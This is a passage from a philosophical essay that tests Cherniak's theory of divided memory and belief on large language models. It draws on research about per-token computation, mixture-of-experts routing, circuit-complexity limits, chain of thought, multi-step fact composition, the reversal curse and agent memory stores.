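Once we know what makes each belief active, we still need fragments only if beliefs come to mind in clusters, so that learning that one is active helps to predict which others are. If every belief has its own cues and comes to mind independently of the rest, grouping them adds nothing. The volunteers' use of one sorting rule for each colour suggests that some knowledge clusters, at least when people learn it that way. It is much less certain that a person's beliefs in general do.

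Finally, Norby argues that fragmentation makes belief too much like other states of mind. If a belief need only guide someone in some circumstances, then something she merely accepts for the sake of conversation meets the same condition. Suppose a friend tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you don't correct him and keep talking about the man with the gold tooth. For a while you act as if the tooth were gold, though you never believe it.

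This is a serious problem for the view that a person believes whatever guides her in at least one situation, but the case differs from Lewis's. You can have in mind both that the tooth isn't gold and that you are going along with your friend, and neither thought gives you a reason to change the other, whereas Lewis had to give something up when he brought together his beliefs about the street and the railroad. A defender of fragmentation could therefore count a state as a belief only if the person would see a conflict between it and her other beliefs when she had them all in mind. Elga and Rayo's test also helps, because one conversation is too little behaviour to show that you believe the tooth is gold.

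## What fixed computation per token does and does not limit

Cherniak said that his model of memory describes human beings and need not hold for every rational agent. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a good test of how far his argument extends, because they store a lot of information and researchers can count exactly how much computation they do. The argument about recall requires only stored information that can conflict or combine, so we can test it on these programs even though philosophers disagree about whether they have beliefs.

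### How a language model produces a token

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that its developers set by training it on an enormous amount of text. The weights usually stay the same after training. The network also needs a context, which is the text so far, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words). Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which produces a new token in four steps:

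1. It turns each token in the context into a list of a few thousand numbers, called a hidden state.
2. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from the hidden states of earlier tokens to each hidden state, drawing most on those that match it best.
3. In the same layer, a feed-forward network then changes each hidden state separately. Researchers have traced much of a model's factual knowledge to the weights of these networks.
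4. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one.

One run through these steps is a forward pass. The program adds the new token to the context and starts another pass.

Because the number of layers is fixed, a pass can't do more computation when the question is harder. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, measured this on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Every prompt of 17 tokens took 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations, whether it asked for an explanation of renewable energy or for a number whose square is four times its double minus twelve. That is about 6.4 billion operations per token, or one multiplication and one addition for each of the model's 3.2 billion weights.

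The amount of computation depends on context length, because attention compares each token with every token before it. A context of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 such pairs, and one of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million. A long easy question therefore takes more computation than a short hard one.

### Cherniak's premises applied to a language model

In a language model, the context and hidden states correspond to Cherniak's short-term memory, and the weights correspond to long-term memory. His first premise, that an agent can reason only from active beliefs, holds more strictly for a model than for a person. People may make some progress on a problem while they sleep, but nothing happens to a model's weights between passes. Two facts stored in the weights can affect each other only through the hidden states in some pass.

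The model's active store is much larger than ours, however. Some models now accept a context of a million tokens, or more than 60,000 sentences at fifteen tokens each. Jones's whole derivation would fit many times over, so a model reading it would not have to recall either of his equations. It might still fail to connect them, since attention has to pick them out from everything else in the context.

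The next two premises apply to anything with a large store of information. If a fact in the weights never affected the hidden states, it would not affect the model's output, and if facts affected the hidden states at random, the output would be useless.

The fourth premise, that the store is too large to search in time, is false of a dense network, which uses all its weights for every token. Llama searches its store exhaustively by performing two operations per weight, and a fast computer finishes this in a small fraction of a second. As in Hopfield's content-addressable memory, a cue acts on the whole store at once, so slow search is again no reason to group beliefs.

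A dense network uses every weight for each token but recalls only some of the facts it stores. When someone asks a model for the capital of France, the weights that store facts about penguins take part in the arithmetic but add almost nothing to the result. Recall is selective because a hidden state can hold only a little information, even though the search covers every weight. Each stored fact can respond to the cue separately, so this selection doesn't require sorting facts into groups.

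### Whether experts divide by subject

An exhaustive search is quick but uses a lot of computing power, so many developers now avoid it. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one. A small router scores every expert for the current hidden state. Only the few highest-scoring experts process it, and the layer adds up their results, weighted by score.

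The French company Mistral announced a model of this kind, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. It has about 1.05 trillion weights. At the announcement, Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) cited documentation that gave 49 billion weights as active for each token, while Mistral's page dated 5 November (Mistral 2026) gives 52 billion. By either figure, the model uses just under 5 per cent of its weights on a token.

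So the fourth premise is partly true of these models, although the obstacle to searching everything is the amount of computation more than the time it takes. Routing is much like reading the labels on 1,000 groups before searching one, except that the router scores all the labels at once.

But the boundaries between experts are, in Cherniak's terms, very permeable. The router chooses experts again for every token at every mixture-of-experts layer. Mistral says an earlier model, Mistral Small 4, has 128 experts and uses four per token, which allows about 10.7 million combinations. Attention then passes information between tokens that went through different experts.

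Cherniak's last step was that an agent searching part of its memory must group its contents by subject. Many researchers expected experts to divide by subject too, with one for medicine and another for mathematics, for example. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested this on two models. It used a second network to find recognizable features in the hidden states, chose the 20 features that best predicted when the router would pick each expert, and sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features would all fall into one cluster if it had a single subject, and into about 16.6 if features went to experts at random. The average was 11.3 clusters in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B. An expert's features are therefore a little more alike than chance would make them, but they cover many unrelated topics.

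Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that training usually penalizes a router that overuses some experts, so if each batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread every subject over many experts. The second is that unrelated material can share an expert without much interference, because it seldom comes up at the same time. Grouping unrelated material is almost the opposite of Cherniak's advice, which is to store related material together.

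Other evidence is more mixed. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, note that the developers of DeepSeek V3 and OLMoE found that texts from different fields use different experts, while the developers of Mixtral found little sign of this. They explain that a router is a very simple function, so it must send similar hidden states to similar experts. Experts therefore specialize by similarity of hidden states, which need not match human subjects. In gpt-oss-20b, the first layer sent the word "apple" to mostly the same experts in everyday text and in computer code, but later layers sent it to increasingly different ones. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) reports that in six models, different experts handle heavily overlapping parts of the hidden state.

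*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that the most important neurons, the small units that make up an expert, vary with the subject of the text by more than the choice of experts can explain. Separate documents on the same subject shared 51 to 76 per cent of their important neurons, well above the figure for different subjects. This fits Cherniak's definition of a compartment, even though the neurons for different subjects are in the same expert.

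Developers can also encourage experts to specialize. *EMO* (2026) describes a training method that makes all the tokens of a document share a small set of experts. Groups of experts then specialize by field without anyone labelling the documents. The aim is to let people run one group alone for work in its field, which is a different benefit from the faster search Cherniak had in mind.

Partial search does not require memory to be grouped by subject. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) presents Engram, a component that stores fixed knowledge under short sequences of tokens and finds each entry by hashing, which calculates a storage location from the sequence. Hashing scatters related entries, yet each lookup uses only a tiny part of the store. The weakness of this method is that a text mentioning petrol retrieves what is stored under "petrol" but not what is stored under "flame".

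### What one forward pass can compute

The network must find a fact quickly and also use it before the pass ends. Computer scientists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates that a signal goes through in turn, so a deeper circuit can carry out more steps that depend on one another.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input gets longer and whose size grows at most polynomially. There is one circuit for each input length. The gates can take any number of inputs and compute "and", "or", "not", or whether more than half of their inputs are true. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that such circuits can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass, provided the precision of its arithmetic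 grows only slowly with the length of the input. David Chiang reached the same conclusion in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) while allowing far more precision than any practical network uses.

A shallow circuit can do some kinds of consistency checking well. It can compare every pair of statements at the same time to find any that deny each other, a check that would take a person with two million beliefs more than 60,000 years. It can also check one row of a truth table, because it can test a whole list of "or" sentences at once.

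Following a chain of rules is much harder for a shallow circuit. An ordinary program can quickly check a set of plain facts and rules of the form "if *p* and *q*, then *r*", but it does so by applying rules in sequence, each depending on earlier results. This problem is P-complete, so if shallow circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in P, which hardly anyone expects. A set of beliefs that a program can check easily may therefore be too hard for one forward pass if the chains are long enough. General satisfiability is harder still. If P and NP differ, no transformer can decide it in one pass for inputs of every length.

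These theorems don't directly limit a network of fixed size, because they describe what happens as inputs grow arbitrarily long. For example, *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) proves that no transformer with fixed precision can tell, at every length, whether a string is a run of zeros followed by the same number of ones. A real network could still get this right for every string short enough to fit in its context. For inputs of any one length, a shallow circuit can answer any question if it is large enough to have all the answers built in.

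Experiments can show where a particular network fails. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on a problem equivalent to applying a list of rotations to an object and naming its final orientation, out of 60 possibilities. The order of the rotations matters. In one pass, a two-layer network could follow about 8 rotations, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. Longer lists didn't change these limits, and the networks failed beyond them even though training had given them the correct orientation after every rotation.

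Researchers have also tried to calculate limits for full-sized models. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives a method for calculating the longest sequence of dependent operations a network can perform without writing anything readable. For Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 elementary operations with a context of 256,000 tokens. A single step of reasoning could use many of these operations. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that a related measure closely follows the number of layers in most models with public weights and has grown slowly in recent years. Models have probably gained stored knowledge much faster than they have gained the ability to reason without writing.

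### Writing the reasoning out

A model can compute in more steps by writing down its intermediate results, which is called chain of thought. Each token it writes joins the context, so the next pass can start from what the last one produced. A chain of 1,000 tokens gives the model 1,000 passes in a row.

Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that a polynomial number of intermediate steps captures, in the words of *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), "exactly the complexity class P". That class includes checking long chains of rules, so the limit on a single pass no longer applies to that task. General satisfiability remains hard for a model that writes out its reasoning, as it is for any other computer, so Cherniak's argument about consistency applies to the model just as it applies to his imaginary machine.

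On the rotation problem, He and colleagues trained small networks to write the orientation after every rotation, and these networks answered perfectly on lists of up to 128 rotations. When filler replaced these written orientations, accuracy fell to chance, about one in 60. Networks that wrote only some of the orientations did no better than chance. Larger models used the method less reliably. When the problem was put in ordinary words, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 62 per cent of lists of four rotations and 29 per cent of lists of eight with its chain of thought, and at most 3 per cent without it.

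In the rotation problem, the prompt contains everything the model needs. More often, some of the facts are in the weights, and the model has to bring them into its context to reason from them step by step. It can't bring them all, since two million beliefs at ten tokens each would take 20 million tokens, twenty times what a million-token context can hold. The premise that an agent can't go through its whole store is therefore false when a dense network looks for one fact, but true when the model has to bring its facts together in its context.

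The model is then in much the same situation as Cherniak's agent. It has to write the few relevant facts without first reviewing the rest, and what it writes next depends on what is already in the context. Suppose someone asks a model how to see into a dark tank, and its chain of thought lists torches, lamps and matches. If nothing in the context leads it to write that the tank holds petrol vapour and that a flame would ignite it, the model may recommend a match, though it would have stated both facts if asked.

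A language model has two advantages over Smith. If its network is dense, each pass searches its whole memory store again, using everything written so far as the cue. What the model has written also stays in its context, while the contents of Smith's short-term memory fade in half a minute.

### The argument from the cost of a pass

Sikka and Sikka draw a much broader conclusion from the fixed amount of computation in a pass. They take this to be about *N*² × *d* operations, where *N* is the number of tokens in the prompt and *d* is the length of a hidden state. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that some problems can be solved in a given amount of time but not in much less. Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt of *N* tokens contains a task that takes *n*³ steps or more, where *n* is smaller than *N*, a language model "will unavoidably hallucinate". Their examples include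 multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers) and checking that a route through a list of cities is the shortest. They add that one model cannot in general check another's answer to such a task.

The argument is based on the computation in only one pass, but a model makes a pass for every token it writes. One of its examples is listing every string of a given length. With two symbols there are eight strings of length three, so listing them takes 24 symbols and about 24 passes, and a longer list would take more. Matrix multiplication is in P, so the result about chain of thought implies that some transformer can do it, given enough tokens, though it doesn't show that any trained model will.

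A task can fit within a single pass even if its number of steps grows faster with *n* than the number of operations in the pass. When *n* is 16, *n*³ is 4,096, while Llama performed 109 billion operations on 17 tokens. At 6.4 billion operations per token, a task of *n*³ steps would exceed the pass's operations only when *n* passed about 80,000.

Yet small networks fail on problems that need very little arithmetic. The two-layer transformer could not apply 16 rotations in order, which a person can do on paper in a few minutes. The main obstacle in one pass is the number of steps that must be done in sequence, and the total amount of computation is a poor guide to that number.

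Sikka and Sikka's claim about checking is weaker still. In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds described a quick way to check whether a matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B*. The method multiplies a random list of numbers by *B* and then by *A*, multiplies the same list by *C*, and compares the results. Each run takes about 3*n*² multiplications, and ten runs miss a wrong answer less than once in a thousand times. For the shortest route through 20 cities, Sikka and Sikka count about 10¹⁷ routes to compare, but only because they rule out shortcuts. An exact method from 1962 takes about 400 million steps. As with truth tables, the slowness of one method doesn't show that the problem is out of reach.

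Sikka and Sikka doubt that models can escape the limit by writing long chains of thought. They argue that each step still uses the same fixed amount of computation. But every computer works by repeating steps of fixed size, so this doesn't limit what a long series of them can do. They also argue that the number of tokens a model may write is far too small for many complex tasks. This is correct for tasks where the computation needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and it is an example of Cherniak's finitary predicament.

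### Paying for consistency in training

A model would need to check its stored beliefs less while answering if training had already made them consistent. A person can't prepare this way, because she acquires thousands of new beliefs while reviewing the old ones. A model's weights stay the same once training ends, and developers can spend months of computing on them. At a billion comparisons a second, a computer could compare all two trillion pairs among two million beliefs in about half an hour.

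However, nobody can yet list a model's beliefs as sentences for a computer to compare, and ordinary training instead rewards a model for predicting the next token in texts that contradict one another. To predict well, a model must be able to continue a vampire novel, an encyclopedia, and the writing of people who are wrong. Something like Cyc's separate microtheories would suit this task better than a single consistent set of beliefs.

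Developers could also train for consistency, but NP-hardness applies to computation during training too. A large amount of computation might remove most conflicts without guaranteeing that none are left. Training may also fail to find a solution that exists, as Rich and colleagues argued about evolution. In one version of the rotation problem, a shallow circuit can compute the correct answer, yet the networks that He and colleagues trained without a chain got only a quarter of the answers right on lists of 128.

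Training could also store useful conclusions in advance, so the model wouldn't have to work them out. But two million beliefs make more pairs than Mistral Large 4 has weights, so it could not store a separate conclusion for each pair. Developers would have to choose which conclusions were likely to be useful. Training cannot replace the steps in problems that need many steps in a row. In experiments by He and colleagues, networks trained with rewards only for correct final answers on lists of 32 rotations were right 71 to 80 per cent of the time with their chains and less than 2 per cent without them.

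Training also cannot prepare a model for everything people will tell it. Suppose the weights held the thousand beliefs of the man who may have dreamt his confusing night, and training had ensured they were consistent. If a user then says the man was awake, the model has to recheck them all, and it can do that only after the user has spoken.

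## Tests of divided knowledge in language models

Cherniak's account of recall leads to a testable prediction about language models. Jones would agree that *a* = *b* and that *b* = *c*, but he misses that *a* = *c* when the two equations are not in his short-term memory together. A model like Jones would correctly answer questions about each of two facts, fail to combine them in a single forward pass, and succeed once both were in its context.

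The usual test is a two-step question, such as "What is the capital of Hamlet's country?" Answering it requires combining the fact that Hamlet's country is Denmark with the fact that Denmark's capital is Copenhagen. The question doesn't mention Denmark, so the model has to arrive at "Denmark" partway through its forward pass and use it to retrieve the second fact. Experimenters make the model answer immediately so that it can't write "Hamlet's country is Denmark" first.

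### How often recent models combine two facts

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) includes a small test of this kind, which gave 20 two-step questions to three models of one to two billion weights. Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-1B correctly answered all 40 questions about the single facts, and Llama-3.2-1B missed only one. But each model correctly answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. When they failed, they typically stopped halfway, for example giving "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country.

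Some correct answers may not come from combining facts. Another question asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. Many texts mention the Eiffel Tower and Paris together, so a model could answer "Paris" without using the fact that the tower is in France.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used a much larger set of questions, each requiring two, three or four facts. They tested GPT-J, a model from 2021 with six billion weights, and the newer Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion. The table includes only questions for which the model knew every fact separately.

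| Facts to combine | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 233 of 531 (44%) | 609 of 1,029 (59%) |
| Three | 133 of 499 (27%) | 330 of 807 (41%) |
| Four | 42 of 220 (19%) | 275 of 672 (41%) |

The newer model does better, but its results for long chains look suspiciously high. If Llama made each connection 59 per cent of the time, it would make all three connections in a four-fact question only about 21 per cent of the time. It scored twice that, so it probably reached many answers without making every connection, for example through a familiar association between the question and the answer.

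Invented facts rule out such shortcuts. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) invented 1,000 entities, divided into two separate halves, with ten facts about each. They trained small networks on all 10,000 facts and on 10,000 two-step sentences about the first half. Then they asked two-step questions about the second half, where the networks had seen every fact but no combinations. An ordinary eight-layer transformer never got more than 1.2 per cent right.

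A full-sized model also has trouble with facts it has recently learned. According to *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion weights, answered 61 per cent of two-step questions about things it already knew. After researchers taught it new facts by fine-tuning (continuing a finished model's training on new text), it answered 38 per cent of two-step questions about those facts. A version with half as many weights answered 30 per cent, so doubling the size did not help much.

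The last part of the prediction, that a model succeeds once both facts are in its context, holds less reliably than one would expect. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to follow a link from one person to another and give the second person's birth year. The seven-sentence prompt contained everything the model needed. Of the models tested, which had up to eight billion weights, only the largest transformers made any progress, answering about half the questions. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

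If Jones missed the conclusion, we would doubt that he had both equations in mind. But a fact in a model's context is not active in quite the same sense, because attention still has to pick it out. It may be more like a page open on a desk than a thought in someone's mind.

These tests do not show how far the largest current models have closed the gap, because the biggest model tested has 14 billion weights, about one seventy-fifth as many as Mistral Large 4. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) compared leading models of the time on questions about real people and things. All of them did better when they wrote out their reasoning, though the difference seemed to shrink as models grew. Larger models may also have memorized more answers, so this is only weak evidence that size improves a model's ability to combine facts.

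### Earlier failures to connect what a model has learned

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early study, found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't recall that same fact when asked about B. GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 per cent of the time, but reversed questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33 per cent of the time.

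Berglund and colleagues also fine-tuned models on statements about imaginary celebrities. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) gives the example "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When prompted with the description, a model was no more likely to produce her name than a random one, but models could reverse the statement if it was in the prompt.

Jack has the same trouble. He knows which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in but can't say who lives in 23-H. Cherniak's compartments don't capture this problem.

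The reversal curse comes from the way developers train most models. A model that learns to predict the next token practises producing the film after "Daphne Barrington", but not the name after the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in a text, got about 80 per cent on one reversal task, while Llama got none right. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and these models did far better on reversed questions. Changing the training helped without any extra computation when the models answered, so the curse is not a limit on resources in Cherniak's sense.

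Balesni and colleagues invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay's birthplace is Showing", and fine-tuned four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 pairs, the training text also contained a two-step question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, with its answer, so the models could learn how to combine facts of this type. For the other 243, it contained only the two separate facts.

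On those 243 sets, the models recalled the single facts and could generally combine them in writing. When they had to answer immediately, they scored no better than chance. However, Llama 3 8B got some answers right when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when Balesni and colleagues put them in the prompt among ten irrelevant sets. These results are close to what Cherniak's account predicts.

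They got a different result when only the first fact was new. For example, they taught Llama that the imaginary Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked in what year that language came out. Llama learned more than 99 per cent of the new facts and knew about 65 per cent of the real ones, so it would have scored about 65 per cent on the two-step questions if it had connected the facts whenever it knew both. It answered about 20 per cent correctly, just under a third of the possible cases. This is good evidence that a model can combine facts within a pass, because no text could have mentioned Nadia's favourite language and its release date together.

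Some methods change one fact in a language model's weights without retraining the whole model. If a model is edited to say that a woman has moved from Paris to Rome, it should also change its answer about which country she lives in. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a set of tests for such consequences and found that the leading editing methods often failed them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of these methods.

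The edited model is a clear example of tacit inconsistency. It outputs both that the woman lives in Rome and that she lives in France, while also correctly placing Rome in Italy. Quine's believer would have revised the connected statements when the first one changed, but nothing in a model does this.

### Three explanations for the failures

A model can know two facts and fail to combine them for several reasons, which call for different remedies:

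- **Weak recall.** The model never retrieves the second fact, or retrieves it too faintly to affect the answer.
- **Late recall.** The model works out the link in a layer that comes after those where the second fact is stored, so it is too late to look it up.
- **Lack of practice.** Training never presented the facts together, so the model did not learn to use one as a step towards the other.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found evidence for late recall. To estimate when each piece of information appeared, they took hidden states from a model processing a two-step question and inserted them into another prompt that made the model describe what the states represented. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, the link between the two steps appeared around layer 8 on average, and the final answer around layer 17. In some models, including Llama 3 8B, the link appeared later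 when the model answered incorrectly.

Biran and colleagues then copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and let the pass continue from there, so the model could use its early layers again. Across six models, this could correct between 32 and 66 per cent of the wrong answers. But they counted a question as corrected if any choice of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer. The figures therefore overstate what a single fixed change would achieve, though they do show that more processing can repair many failures.

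Late recall can't be the whole explanation for newly taught facts. Balesni and colleagues note that if models stored facts in random layers, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be about 50 per cent rather than at chance. They also trained Llama to store the first facts in its early layers and the second facts in later ones, but it still could not combine them.

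Liu and colleagues found evidence of weak recall using the same method of describing hidden states. When a model knew every fact but got the combined question wrong, the later facts in the chain left only faint traces in the early layers, and the later layers often failed to make the right answer stand out. Models also don't always work through a chain in order. In four-fact questions, Llama 3's final answer tended to appear at the end of the question around layer 4, before the first link appeared around layer 6. This makes it harder to attribute every failure to models running out of layers while looking up facts in order, though the method can miss information present in another form.

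The simplest version of the practice explanation, that a model can combine two facts only if it has seen those two together, is false, because Llama could combine Nadia's favourite language with what it knew about Scala. A more precise version seems to be right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts, some of which also appeared in two-step examples. They then tested it on new combinations:

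| First fact appeared in two-step examples | Second fact appeared in two-step examples | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Marked improvement, later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

Whether a network can answer a two-step question depends mostly on how it learned the second fact. When it learns the single fact that Denmark's capital is Copenhagen, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers pass it to the output. In a two-step question, the lower layers find "Denmark", so the upper layers have to look up the capital. They have learned to do this if the fact was the second step in some training example, but not if the network learned it only as a single fact.

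This may also explain why Llama did better with Scala than with Showing. Pretraining text often refers to real things indirectly, so the model probably had to use many real facts as second steps during training. It never had to do this with the invented birthplaces that Balesni and colleagues held back.

The remedies for lack of practice suggest that a network represents the link between two facts inconsistently. Balesni and colleagues suspected that the hidden state that makes a model say "Denmark" differs from its state after reading "Denmark", and that only the second is useful for looking up another fact. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* supports this idea. Three models answered between 62 and 71 per cent of two-step questions correctly when a new fact led to the state that results from reading a name, but about 22 per cent when it led to a state that only made them say the name.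 With a method based on this finding, Qwen2.5-14B answered 78 per cent of two-step questions about newly taught facts correctly, twice as many as with ordinary fine-tuning.

Zhang and Chen built the conversion into the network. Their design runs the same four layers twice, and between the runs it converts the network's guess at the link into the form an input word takes. When training rewarded only correct final answers, two of the three variants answered nearly all the questions about the second half of the imaginary world. When the networks had to predict every token, as language models do, the best variant peaked at an average of 78 per cent and then got worse, although it could still recall both facts separately. Ordinary training can thus erode a model's existing ability to combine facts.

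### Which failures come from limited resources

Late recall is a resource limit of the kind Cherniak had in mind, because a pass has a fixed number of layers.

Weak recall looks the same as Smith's lapse but does not come from a partial search. A dense network uses all its weights on every pass, so when a fact fails to appear, the cue must have activated it too weakly.

Lack of practice is mostly a matter of what the model has learned. In Zhang and Chen's experiment, the ordinary eight-layer network did as much computation per token as the plain looped one, and neither could answer the questions. Their successful design added fewer than 3,000 weights to the looped network's 3.4 million, though it also processed some extra hidden states. Storage still matters indirectly, because an ordinary transformer can't reuse its lower layers for the second step and has to store a second copy of each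 fact in higher layers. A model with limited storage and training text will not make that copy for every fact it knows.

A model doesn't need to practise every combination of facts, which matters because an agent's training is limited too, as Cherniak might point out. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a fact that had served as the second step in some examples worked with first facts that had never appeared in any. The practice a model needs therefore grows with the number of facts, so it is much less demanding than storing every conclusion.

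### Whether the failures follow subject boundaries

If a model's knowledge were divided into compartments by subject, it would combine two facts about chemistry more easily than a fact about chemistry and one about music. None of these experiments compares the two cases, and no published test seems to have done so while controlling for the other causes of failure.

Zhang and Chen's networks learned to combine some facts in one half of their imaginary world but not in the other. The halves were in a sense separate bodies of knowledge, but they were not compartments divided by subject, because both used the same 50 relations and sentence forms. The only relevant difference was that one half had appeared in two-step examples.

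Models' success at combining real facts also varies greatly with the type of link. In tests from 2024 that excluded likely shortcuts, the best models combined facts about 80 per cent of the time when the link was a country, but only about 5 per cent when it was a year. A question with a year as the link might ask who hosted the Olympics in the year an actor was born. The difference could come from subject boundaries, since such questions often jump from biography to sport. It could equally come from practice, because writers say things about "her country" far more often than about "the year of her birth".

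The questions about Nadia also cross a boundary, from a person's tastes to the history of computing. Llama answered some of them, so any barrier between those subjects is incomplete. The experiment had no matching questions within one subject, so we can't tell whether a barrier lowered the score.

A proper test would use invented facts, because experimenters can control exactly what a model reads about them. They could make up several hundred people, compounds and songs, and teach a model facts that link them. Half of the two-step questions would stay within one subject, such as "What colour is the compound that reacts with zelium?", and half would cross subjects, such as "What colour is the compound that the singer of 'Low Tide' is named after?" The experimenters would then need to do the following:

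1. Give the model equal practice with every fact, both alone and as the second step of other examples.
2. Put the facts in separate documents, and use the same kinds of link in both groups of questions.
3. Check that the model knows each single fact, and score only the questions for which it does.
4. Ask each question once with an immediate answer and once with both facts in the prompt.

If a model's memory is divided by subject, it should score lower on questions that cross subjects than on questions within one subject when it must answer from its weights. This gap should shrink or disappear when the facts are in the prompt. If the model scored the same on both groups of questions in every condition, its failures would be unrelated to subject. The experimenters could also vary the style of the documents independently of their subject, since the firefighters divided their knowledge by occasion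 and a model might do something similar.

### Agents that keep notes outside the model

Many developers now give a model a second long-term memory, outside its weights. They run the model inside a program, called an agent, that saves notes and documents as it works and copies a few into the context when they seem relevant. To choose them, the program usually turns each item and the current question into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, then fetches the items whose lists are most similar to the question's.

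Cherniak's argument about recall applies almost unchanged to such an agent. The model can reason from a note only while the note is in its context, and the stored notes soon take up more space than the context has. For example, 100,000 notes of 50 tokens each take up 5 million tokens. The agent therefore has to choose a few notes without the model first reading the rest.

Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant in March that her daughter can't eat nuts, and it saves a note. In June she asks it for a cake recipe for Saturday's party. The assistant retrieves its notes about cakes and parties but not the one about nuts, which mentions neither, so it suggests an almond cake. If she asked whether her daughter could eat almonds, it would retrieve the note and say no. Smith makes the same mistake, but here we can be certain the belief was in storage the whole time, because anyone can read the file.

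Only Cherniak's premise about slow search needs changing, since a computer can compare a question with all 100,000 notes in a fraction of a second. For much larger stores this becomes slow, so programmers often do what Cherniak recommended. They sort the lists of numbers into clusters and search only the clusters nearest to the question. A million notes are commonly sorted into several thousand clusters, not far from the 1,000 groups that gave the shortest search in the earlier example. Notes on similar subjects usually share a cluster, so the clusters are real compartments. They can also cause the failure that Cherniak described, because the program may skip the cluster that contains the note it needs.

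An external store also accumulates conflicting entries. If the woman moves from Leeds to York, the store may contain both "lives in Leeds" and "lives in York", and a question about local dentists could retrieve either or both. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark that gives an agent information bit by bit, as a user would in conversation. It tests whether the agent can find facts, learn from examples, understand a long text as a whole, and stop using information that later messages have replaced.

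The part about replaced information is the most relevant to Cherniak. The agent receives a long list of facts, some of which contradict earlier ones, and should rely on the latest version. Some questions ask about a single fact, and others require combining several. In the 2025 results, every system answered fewer than one in ten of the questions that required combining facts correctly on the longest lists. The systems included models that read the whole list in their context, programs that fetched passages from it, and commercial memory products.

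The combined questions are understandably the hardest, because the agent needs the latest version of every fact in the chain, and one outdated note is enough to produce a wrong answer. An agent that found the right version 80 per cent of the time would get all the facts in a three-fact chain only about half the time. Even the models with everything in their context failed, so missing notes were not the only cause. These models had the same trouble as those that could not follow a link through seven sentences.

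More recent benchmarks distinguish between kinds of conflict. *MemCalib* (2026), which tests how agents use memories in health, coding and general assistance, counts conflicts between a memory and the task, between a memory and the facts, and between two memories. Only the last kind is an inconsistency within the memory store. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) deals with conflicts that an agent can't resolve by choosing one memory. For example, a user might say that he wants to save money and also that he always wants the best hotel. Both statements describe him, so deleting the older one would be a mistake. An agent that followed Cherniak's ideal consistency condition too literally would keep removing such conflicts, making its picture of the user less accurate.

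An agent could try to remove real conflicts whenever it saves a note, by fetching the ten most similar notes and asking the model whether any of them disagree. This would catch the Leeds and York conflict, but it would miss the dam example if the three beliefs came from different conversations, because no two of them conflict. Checking every combination of notes would take a great deal of computation. A hundred thousand notes make about five billion pairs, so at 100 tokens per pair the model would have to read 500 billion tokens. There are about 30,000 times as many groups of three. Cherniak's argument about consistency therefore applies to the store too, at a size that a busy agent could easily reach.

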